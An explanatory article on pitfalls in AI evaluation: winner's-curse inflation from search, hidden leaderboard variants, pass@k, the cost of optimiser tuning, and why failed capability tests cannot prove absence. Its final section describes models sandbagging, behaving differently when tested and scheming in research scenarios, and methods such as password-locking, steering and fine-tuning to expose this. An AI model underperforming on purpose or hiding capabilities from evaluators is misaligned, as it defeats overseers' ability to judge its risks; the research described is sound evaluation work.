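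Two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds found the one-transaction trick. A researcher who ran three seeds would have had about a 15% chance of finding it, and one who ran ten would have had a 44% chance. More search therefore makes it more likely that the top score comes from a fault in the test. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run more seeds, because a small number of seeds would probably have missed the fault.

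The fault may also explain AdaEvolve's first place with one seed. If both runs scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, lower than either rival's score. Oved and colleagues kept all the programs in their results so that others could compare the results with earlier work.

### How search inflates a score

A search can produce misleading scores even when the checker works perfectly. Suppose an evaluator tests 50 scaffolds on 100 questions each, and all of them have a true accuracy of 40%. Their measured accuracies will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring scaffold will appear to have an accuracy of about 51%, which is 11 points too high.

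In general, the inflation is about

κ × √(p(1 − p)/m)

where p is the true accuracy, m is the number of questions, and κ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives the inflation in percentage points when p is 40%.

| Scaffolds tried | κ | 100 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
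| 200 | 2.75 | 13.5 | 6.7 |

Using four times as many questions halves the inflation, while trying four times as many scaffolds raises it only slightly. The inflation is also smaller when the scaffolds tend to fail on the same questions. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the inflation falls from 11 points to about 8.

Real scaffolds differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the share. If s is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and e is that of the measurement errors, the genuine part of the winner's lead over the average candidate is on average

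s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the true accuracies of the 50 scaffolds have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best-scoring scaffold will then appear about 16 points better than average but will really be only about 8 points better, which still makes the search worth doing.

Hu and Tang also measured the inflation directly. They had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a small development set. The final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 other questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. GEPA, a program that writes prompts, had the same problem on a task of sorting bank customers' queries. With 16 development questions, it appeared to gain 18.8 points by its own scores, but the real gain was 1.2. This kind of selection noise may also explain part of the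 drop that Gideoni and colleagues saw when they moved their searched scaffolds to a new contest.

Even a test on fresh questions leaves some uncertainty. Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions that the search had not used. These estimates of the gain were right on average, but a single one was typically off by about 6 points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the useful quantity is the average score on fresh data if someone reran the whole search with the same budget and used whatever prompt it returned. In tests with eleven models, the winning prompt scored 1 to 3 points above the paper's estimate of a related quantity. That gap is only weak evidence that the winner's score is inflated, because the estimate averages all the shortlisted prompts with nearly equal weights. A prompt scoring 35% gets only about 5% more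 weight than one scoring 30%. Some of the gap is therefore the real advantage of choosing a good prompt.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test many private variants of a model and publish only the best score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. It found none from academic laboratories.

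To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. But a company that can withdraw the lower score gains those places by luck. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

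They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of that difference may be real, since one version may have been better. The same is true of Meta's 27 variants. Meta has not published all of their scores, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the published score was luck.

The paper's simulations are less useful than these live tests. In one place the paper reports that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. The paper discloses that several of its authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

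Variants of one model usually resemble each other, which limits the inflation. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to be statistically reliable even if nobody had tested hidden variants.

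### Repeated attempts at one problem

The same mathematics applies when a model attempts one problem many times. Give each attempt a score of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let p be the chance of success. The expected best of k independent attempts is then the chance that at least one succeeds:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers use pass@k to mean the chance of at least one success in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and 98% in 200.

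As with budget curves, the obvious estimate is too low. If a model succeeds once in ten attempts, putting p = 0.1 into the formula gives a 41% chance of at least one success in five attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) instead calculates what fraction of the possible groups of five from those ten attempts include the success. Half do, so the unbiased estimate is 50%.

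When a test has many problems, evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each problem and then average the results, as *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) does. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and another always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. Both score 10% with one attempt. With 20 attempts, the first reaches 88% and the second is still at 10%. Predicting results for many attempts from a few is hard for a related reason. Success rates on difficult problems can be extremely small, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, which makes them hard to estimate from a small sample.

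### Why success has to be recognisable

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a user needs to know which one. Ten random guesses at a multiple-choice question with four options have a 94% chance of including the right answer, which is no use to someone who can't tell which guess was right. Repeated attempts help most when answers are easy to check, such as by running a program against a thorough set of tests or trying a password on a file.

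In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a small Llama model attempted problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. The researchers also tried picking one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers. Both methods missed almost all the extra correct answers. Over the same range, the method that improved more raised the share of problems answered correctly from 40.50% to 41.41%.

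*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found a similar gap on 186 geometry problems that a model had got wrong on a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the model produced a correct answer for 79% of them, but neither majority voting nor a trained checker could pick out all of these answers.

An imperfect checker limits what more attempts can achieve. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones will pass. If the user takes the first answer that passes, it will be right only 17% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

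Extra trials can even make the chosen answer worse. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), researchers scored attempts at finding patterns in DNA on a small test and then on a fuller one. The two scores mostly agreed, but in one pool of attempts, a faulty attempt scored highest on the small test. As the researchers drew more attempts from that pool, they selected the faulty one more often, and the average score of their choice on the fuller test fell. In another pool, with no such attempts, that average rose and then levelled off.

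A checker's error rate can also change with the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding more language models as judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. It recommends remeasuring the checker's error rate whenever the model changes.

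## Should the cost of tuning count in a speed comparison?

When a training method is fast only after tuning, a speed comparison can include the tuning time or leave it out. Someone who will train only one model should include it, but it matters much less to someone who can spread it over many similar models. AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times training methods on fixed hardware, has separate rules for these two situations, and the choice of rules can change which method looks best.

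### AlgoPerf's two sets of rules

MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks, runs AlgoPerf. Entrants submit an optimiser along with its settings. The organisers measure how long the optimiser takes to reach a target score on each of several tasks, such as translation and speech recognition. They fix the data and the network for each task, so entrants can't gain by changing the model.

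*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced AlgoPerf, describes both sets of rules. Under external tuning, the entrant supplies a search space or a list of configurations. The organisers try several configurations on each task and count only the time of the fastest. They originally planned 20 trials but used five in the first competition to save compute. External tuning imitates a user who tries settings in parallel on a few machines.

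Under self-tuning, the method must use one configuration for every task or adjust itself during training. Any time it spends trying out settings counts toward its measured time. This imitates a user with one machine. The time limit for self-tuning entrants was three times the external-tuning limit in the first competition and is now 1.5 times.

Both rulesets use the same scoring. If a method takes r times as long as the fastest method on a task, it earns (4 − r)/3 points for that task, or nothing if r is above 4 or the method misses the target. The final score is the average over all tasks. A method that takes twice as long as the fastest still earns two thirds of a point, so missing a target usually lowers the score more than being slow.

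### When tuning pays for itself

Suppose method A takes 10 hours to train a model without tuning. Method B takes 7 hours, but finding its configuration requires five 7-hour trials. Under external-tuning rules, B is faster, at 7 hours to A's 10. If the trials count, B's first model takes 35 machine-hours.

The winning trial has already produced that first model, and each later one takes B 7 hours. N models of the same kind therefore take 10N hours with A and 35 + 7(N − 1) hours with B. Nine models take 90 hours with A and 91 with B, while ten take 100 with A and 98 with B, so B takes less total time from the tenth model on. If the developer discards the trial models and trains again from scratch, B takes less total time from the twelfth.

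In general, if A takes a hours and B takes b hours after k equally long trials, B is cheaper once

N > (k − 1) × b / (a − b).

When a speedup is small, it takes many models to recover the time spent on tuning. If B took 9 hours instead of 7, with trials of the same length, it would save time overall only from the 37th model. The same kind of calculation gives the 750 runs needed to recover the energy spent on finding the Evolved Transformer.

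With five machines, B's trials would all finish in 7 hours, and its first model would be ready 3 hours before A's. B would use 3.5 times as much machine time as A, which may not matter to someone in a hurry whose machines would otherwise be idle.

*ATTUNE* (2026) reports break-even points for a real system, an AI agent that adjusts training software to process text faster. The savings cover the average cost of the agent's search after 0.2 days of training for the model MiniMax-M2, 0.9 days for GLM-4.5 and 2.0 days for Llama-3.1-405B. Large training runs can last for weeks, so a single run could easily save more than the search cost.

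The break-even formula holds only if the tuned configuration also suits the later models, and it may not. AlgoPerf has two speech-recognition tasks that use the same recordings but different networks. For NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, the learning rates that work best on one task barely overlap with those that work best on the other. A developer who switched networks might have to tune again.

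### The first competition

*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first competition, which had 18 submissions and eight main tasks. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimiser, won under external tuning, taking about 28% less time than a NAdamW baseline that also had five trials. Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights during training instead of following a preset schedule for lowering the learning rate, won under self-tuning. It took 8% less time than the self-tuning baseline and was the only entrant to beat it.

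Of the two winners, Shampoo took about 24% less time than the self-tuning version of Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven tasks that both completed. But Shampoo had five machines trying different configurations, while Schedule-Free AdamW had one. If all five machines stop when the first reaches the target, Shampoo uses 3.8 times as much machine time for its first model. By the formula above, its total machine time becomes lower than Schedule-Free AdamW's from about the 13th model of the same kind.

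Tuning can make an entrant much slower when it counts towards the measured time. NAdamW Sequential ran three fixed configurations one after another, while the self-tuning baseline used the same optimiser with one configuration. The sequential entrant took 92% longer on average. It was only slightly slower on the MRI task but took almost three times as long on translation.

### The 2026 results

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 new and old submissions under the self-tuning rules, on nine tasks. The table shows some of the submissions, ranked by time, by training steps, and by time with every target made 10% easier. JAX and PyTorch are programming frameworks.

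| Submission | Targets reached | Rank by hours | Rank by steps | Rank by hours, easier targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, effectively AdamW | 6 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Lion | 4 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| AdEMAMix, as intended | 3 | 12 | 11 | 2 |

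The second-place submission used AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW and phases it in gradually. The phase-in was set to take 500,000 steps, but the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the submission was effectively standard AdamW. A version that phased the average in properly came twelfth. This fits with Wen and colleagues' finding that a well-tuned AdamW was hard to beat by much on language models.

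Ranking by steps instead of hours moved no submission by more than one place, but this is weak evidence that the choice of unit hardly matters. Kasimbeg and colleagues had no results beyond the time limit, so a method with slow but effective steps counts as a failure in both rankings if it ran out of time. Entrants also choose how much data to process per step, so a step in one submission may take more computation than a step in another.

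The targets had a larger effect on the ranking. AdEMAMix as intended rose from twelfth to second when the targets were made 10% easier, because it had narrowly missed several of them. Muon in PyTorch was the fastest submission on two tasks but came sixth because it missed five targets. A user who would accept a slightly worse model might therefore choose a submission other than the top-ranked one.

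### The cost of using one configuration everywhere

Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much speed an optimiser loses when one configuration is used for every task. They ran 100 configurations of each of four optimisers on all nine tasks. A speed of 1 means reaching the target at the external-tuning time limit, and a speed of 2 means reaching it in half that time. The table compares the best average speed of any single configuration with the average speed when each task uses its own best configuration.

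| Optimiser | One configuration | Best for each task | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| Muon | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| DiLoCo | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

NAdamW is slightly ahead when all tasks share one configuration, but Muon is 31% ahead when each task has its own. A team that can tune for each task should therefore look closely at Muon, while NAdamW is the safer choice for a team that can't.

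The per-task figures are probably a little high, because each uses the best of 100 results, and some of the times are projections for runs that hadn't reached the target. The search ranges also differed, with DiLoCo's learning rate varying by a factor of about three and Muon's by a factor of 1,000. Only one of DiLoCo's 100 configurations did very badly, compared with 71 of Muon's, but whoever chose DiLoCo's narrow range had already ruled out many bad values.

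### Tuning that happens before the clock starts

Self-tuning rules still leave a lot of tuning out of the measured time. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* allows a default configuration even if it came from a search that used a lot of compute, because the same default has to work on every task. The intended version of AdEMAMix got its settings from the 100-configuration experiment, which took 900 training runs on the same nine tasks, and none of those runs counted towards its time.

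A method that users don't have to tune may still have needed a lot of tuning by its developers. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) tested optimisers that set their own learning rate. With the default settings from papers or public code, one optimiser reached a single AlgoPerf target and the rest reached none. The researchers then searched for better defaults. For each of the two most promising optimisers, they tried 200 configurations at each of three training lengths on eight tasks, a total of 4,800 runs. With the new defaults, these two reached four or five targets each, but they were not clearly better than AdamW or NAdamW with defaults found by a similar search.

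The tuning behind the defaults may not matter to users if the defaults work on new tasks. Medapati, Kasimbeg and colleagues (2025), in *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters*, tested this by running 200 NAdamW configurations on eight tasks and choosing a list of five for other people to try. They repeated the selection eight times, leaving out a different task each time and then testing the list on it. The lists reached the target on seven of the eight left-out tasks. On most tasks, they were also more than three times as efficient as a random search of the full range. The original search took 1,600 runs, but if 100 teams use the list, that is 16 runs per team.

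### What each unit leaves out

Trials are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how long each trial took or how good the search space was. In one experiment from *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, AdamW had 20 trials drawn from either a narrow or a broad range of settings. The narrow range gave better results on all eight tasks, and on one image task it lowered the error rate from 24.3% to 23.3%. A trial count also leaves out the work of choosing what to try. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, a language model beat a standard tuner and needed fewer trials, but that count excludes the compute used to run the language model.

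Searches on different hardware can be compared by counting arithmetic operations. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) reports a search that took 8.15×10^20 operations, about twice as many as all five runs of the 2017 evolutionary search for image classifiers. The search used small models to predict good settings for large ones, so the number of operations it needed hardly depends on the size of the final model. An operation count excludes the time that chips spend waiting for data, which users still pay for.

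Hours include that waiting time, but they also depend on the software. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, a step of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 took over five times as long in JAX as in PyTorch on one speech task, but more than twice as long in PyTorch as in JAX on one image task. A total in hours may also cover only part of the work. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) states that its compute total covers the final runs but excludes roughly a million further GPU-hours of development. Those excluded hours would be enough to train its largest model about 24 times.

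A dollar figure for tuning can combine machine time, language model fees and salaries. The break-even times in *ATTUNE*, for example, leave out the cost of running the agent, about $58 per search on MiniMax-M2 and $112 on GLM-4.5. A total in dollars would include this cost as well as machine time. But prices change and large customers get discounts, so the same search can cost two laboratories very different amounts.

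Human labour is the hardest to measure. An hour of an expert's time may achieve more than a day of a beginner's, and few people log either. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* calls measuring the tuning effort behind a new training method "nearly impossible". Researchers could try 1,000 ideas on a few tasks, publish the one that worked and truthfully say that it needed little tuning. The paper's solution is to test methods on new tasks, since hidden tuning does no harm if the method still works there.

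The first AlgoPerf competition included six altered versions of its tasks to help show whether a submission was good in general or just well tuned to the main tasks. The altered versions hardly changed the ranking, and Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended dropping them to save compute and staff time. The 2026 scores use only the nine main tasks, which makes it harder to detect submissions that are just well tuned to those nine.

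### The case for each answer

Teja S and colleagues want optimiser benchmarks to include the compute used for the search, because it shows how easy a method is to use in practice. Including it helps people who will train only one model. In the example with methods A and B, such a person would use 35 machine-hours instead of 10 if they chose B because of its 7-hour result. Leaving out the search also favours methods that depend heavily on tuning, and laboratories with the resources to do a lot of it.

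The argument for leaving tuning out is that the amount a method needs can fall without any change to the method. Someone may publish better defaults or a good list of configurations, as Medapati and colleagues did. Counting the tuning needed today would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether Muon can train faster than AdamW at all.

That researcher still needs to tune both methods thoroughly. Five trials are too few to show an optimiser with many hyperparameters at its best, so AlgoPerf's external-tuning results show what a modest search achieves. The researcher also needs to tune both methods for speed. In another experiment in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, AdamW reached nearly the same error on an image task with a limit of 186,666 steps as with 233,333. Researchers who only want the lowest error have little reason to look for the shorter run, so a new method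 can look 20% faster than their published result without being any better.

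## Why does a failed test not show that an AI system lacks a capability?

A failed test shows only that an AI system failed with the prompts, tools and other settings the evaluators tried. Someone else may find settings that work. To conclude that the system lacks the capability, evaluators also need evidence that searching for more settings would not have helped, which is hard to get. This matters most for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because developers cite failed tests as a reason to release a model.

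### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Elicitation, like other tuning, is a search through configurations. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, it can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, one reasonable prompt that works is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't prove that it lacks one, however many are tried, because an untried prompt might work.

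Barring luck in the scoring, a test score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and that bound depends on the search budget. The model may be able to do much more than its score shows. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the software flaws in one test and 71% after other researchers built a new scaffold for it.

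Developers who argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous need more than a low score. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out such an argument for cyberattacks. In simplified form, it runs:

1. The model failed a set of test tasks.
2. Anyone who could use the model to do serious harm could also get it to pass those tasks.
3. More searching, within the budget of the people who might misuse the model, would not have made it pass.
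4. Therefore those people can't use the model to do serious harm.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the premise about further search. Goemans and colleagues write that this premise could be false because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model underperformed on purpose. They assume there are no other important causes.

A model may fail every trial by chance even if it can sometimes do the task. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* therefore treats absence as a question of whether the model's success rate is below a stated limit. By the pass@k formula, 30 straight failures rule out success rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 1% takes 299 straight failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who wrote the paper, found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. But even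 thousands of trials only rule out bad luck with the configuration that the evaluators used, and provide little evidence about what the model would do with a better scaffold.

How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to find the capability if the model had it. Suppose evaluators start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability. If their search would find it 90% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that probability to 9% (0.05/0.55). If the search would find it only 20% of the time, the probability is still 44% after a failure. A failed test is therefore some evidence that the capability is absent, but evaluators need to know how good their search is to judge how strong that evidence is.

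### Where the comparison with tuning breaks down

People keep searching for better ways to use a model long after its release, whereas an optimiser competition has a closing date. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that scaffolds and training methods might improve radically, and that no team of evaluators can substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, the developer can retest it as methods improve and restrict it if necessary, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

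The best attainable score is also unknown. This matters less to someone comparing two optimisers, who needs to know only which one is ahead, than to a safety evaluator, who needs to know how far a model is from a dangerous level. Evaluators often stop when extra effort brings little improvement, but they may only have exhausted their own search space. GPT-4 Turbo's score could have levelled off near 5% with the old scaffold and still jumped with the new one. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's best.

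Training a model to copy human methods may also fail to show its full capability. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants. A model trained to imitate people could therefore do worse than one that used a strategy better suited to its strengths.

A language model may fail a test because it recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging. A developer could also train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to emit less during emissions tests. Extra trials then add little evidence, because they all fail for the same reason.

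*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) cites studies in which leading models behaved differently when someone was testing them, lowered their performance to match weaker systems, and schemed in scenarios researchers had set up. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the leading models were very unlikely to be capable of this kind of deception, but that judgement is now out of date.

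Models can also underperform without planning to. Redwood Research mentions models that still avoid harmful tasks after training meant to make them help with everything, and models that imitate what a person would write instead of solving the problem. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

### Tests with a known answer

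Researchers can test how well an elicitation method finds capabilities by hiding one in a model and seeing whether the method recovers it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with "password-locked" models, which they trained to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They knew from each model's score with the password what it could do, so they could measure how much of that performance each method recovered without the password.

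Fine-tuning on good examples recovered most of the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, a single worked example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password. But when the examples came from a mediocre model, performance stayed below its full level however many examples there were. This is a problem for evaluators whose model is better than anyone who could write examples for it.

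Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no worked examples. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model, which imitated a very weak system, rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reward.

In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several techniques on models of this kind. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden capabilities in that comparison, but only fine-tuning worked for writing programs. It also reports that activation steering failed. This technique changes the numbers inside a network while it runs, usually by adding a fixed amount in a chosen direction.

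A year later, Le and colleagues got steering to work on multiple-choice questions by changing the operation. They replaced the network's internal state h with

h − (h·v)v + t*v

where v is the direction that best separates the model's honest answers from its deliberately bad ones, and t* is the typical value along that direction when it answers honestly. This sets the value outright instead of nudging it. In one small model, the value was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked, and accuracy hardly changed until the value had moved about 60% of the way. Setting it to zero, less than a third of the way, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance.

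Across eleven locked models, the new method recovered 94% to 101%, about as much as fine-tuning. On three models that Hofstätter's team had released, it recovered 99%, 94% and 44%. So the 2025 finding that steering fails was itself based on a limited search. But the method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly, and Le and colleagues got them by using the password. A real evaluator would have to find another source. The method also recovered nothing from models with an extra defence, circuit-breaking, which scrambles the internal state at every step.

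In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models had hidden capabilities. Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a blind test. One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

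After 160 hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed Cedar and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught Cedar but still got only two of the five right. The table includes results from analysis after the game.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised false alarms about honest models |
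| Changing the prompt | Some honest models improved more than Cedar did |
| Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal state | Flagged Cedar, failed on Oak and raised false alarms about honest models |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | No improvement in Cedar or Oak |
| Training on an answer from a different test | Worked on Cedar, which underperformed on many tests, but this method fails on models that underperform on only a few |
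| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Recovered all the hidden performance, but also raised some honest models' scores |

Oak underperformed only on a hacking test that required tools. Training Oak on that test would have exposed it, but the team ran out of time to set up the training.

Oak also illustrates a difficulty that Redwood Research describes. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train a model on five and test it on the other five. If the model hides only its ability to collude with other AI systems, and the collusion task is one of the five used for testing, the training may not stop the model from hiding that ability. A model that underperforms on many tasks is easier to deal with, because ordinary training is likely to stop the underperformance.

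These experiments are good evidence that prompting alone can miss a lot, and that fine-tuning on a few good examples is a much stronger search. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning will work on a model that sandbags without being deliberately trained to. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into a tiny model from the start of its training, unlocking it took two to four times as much data as when they added the lock afterwards. Probes are not yet a reliable substitute, since *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that they vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

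### Whose budget?

Anyone who claims that nobody can make a model do something has to specify who might try. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power. Suppose a model finds a working attack in 0.1% of attempts, and success is easy to recognise. Someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of getting one, while a group that makes 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed. If 10,000 people try once each, about ten of them will succeed, even though each had little chance.

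Evaluators can plausibly do more searching than the ordinary users and small groups they are worried about. Redwood Research imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone terrorists and probably be more skilled. Evaluators may also have advantages over outsiders, such as access to the weights and to versions of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these advantages disappear if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

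States are much harder for evaluators to match. They may have large budgets, specialist staff and private data, such as a secret collection of software flaws, that would make their fine-tuning more effective. Outsiders can't easily estimate states' capabilities because the information is classified. Barnett and Thiergart add that a state may have little reason to use a model that is no better than its own experts, but this is less reassuring as models improve or automate attacks at scale.

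Goemans and colleagues therefore want the amount of elicitation to depend on the threat. Limited elicitation may be enough if the concern is misuse by an amateur, but a more sophisticated attacker calls for the best methods available. The EU's code of practice already sets the higher standard for companies that sign it, and according to the Future of Life Institute, these companies must also match their elicitation to the model's expected use.

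If the worry is that a model might act on its own, no human budget is the right standard for a test, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator had managed to bring out. Fine-tuning helps less here, because people can't write examples of skills they don't have, such as finding kinds of software flaws that nobody has discovered.

A company choosing a model, by contrast, wants to know what its own staff will get from the model with the time and tools they have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of governments, says that tests of typical performance should reflect how the model would perform in practice. A score from a scaffold that took specialists months to build is a poor guide to what a customer will get by typing in a plain question.

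### The cost of each error

If evaluators underestimate a model, its developer may release something dangerous with too few safeguards. If they overestimate it, the developer may hold back a safe and useful model, or customers may pay for performance they never get. Let p be the probability that a model has a dangerous capability, D the cost of releasing it if it does, and H the cost of holding it back if it doesn't. Holding it back has the lower expected cost when pD > (1 − p)H, or

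p > H / (D + H)

If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should hold the model back whenever p, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 1%. For a failed search to justify release, evaluators who start with p at 50% would then need a search method that finds the capability about 99% of the time when it is present. If the two errors were equally bad, any failed search would justify release from that starting point. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that this risk calls for higher standards when researchers check a machine-learning model against the outside world.

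Stronger elicitation reduces underestimates of capability but can produce overestimates. In the blind test, training on a single example raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The rest of the gain probably came from new learning or a better fit to the test. In tic-tac-toe, one example took most models close to a perfect score, which greatly overstated how well they played. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen.

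Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals, who may fail a task because of poor memory or motor control even though they understand it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this point to grammar tests for language models and adds that a model can also score well by using shortcuts, without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

Developers can guard against underestimating a model's capabilities by setting the warning threshold below the level that worries them. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends such a buffer to allow for weak elicitation, and sometimes for better methods discovered after release. A larger buffer means holding back or restricting more safe models, so its size should depend on how the harm of doing that compares with the harm of missing a dangerous capability.

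### Can anyone rule a capability out?

A sceptic can answer any failed test by saying that more elicitation might work, as a comment in the forum discussion *Development and interpretation of evals is complicated* does. Knowing that a model will never do something, whatever techniques people invent later, would require something close to a complete science of AI. Barnett and Thiergart likewise conclude that tests of a model's behaviour can't establish an upper limit on its capabilities.

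The sceptic is right that tests can't permanently guarantee that a model lacks a capability. But this is true of every model, however weak, so on its own it can't help anyone decide which models to release. A reply in *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* proposes predicting a range of capabilities instead of seeking strict guarantees. Developers would agree on a threshold beforehand and treat the model differently if the top of the range crossed it.

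Evaluators can also limit the claim to a stated budget. For example, they might report that 20 specialists who could fine-tune the model, spend $1 million on computing and use any method published by June could not get it to pass a certain set of tasks. Another team could refute this by succeeding with the same resources. The claim helps evaluators decide whether the model should be released if the people they are worried about have clearly smaller budgets. Ruling out sandbagging requires separate evidence, such as the results of fine-tuning the model on good examples.

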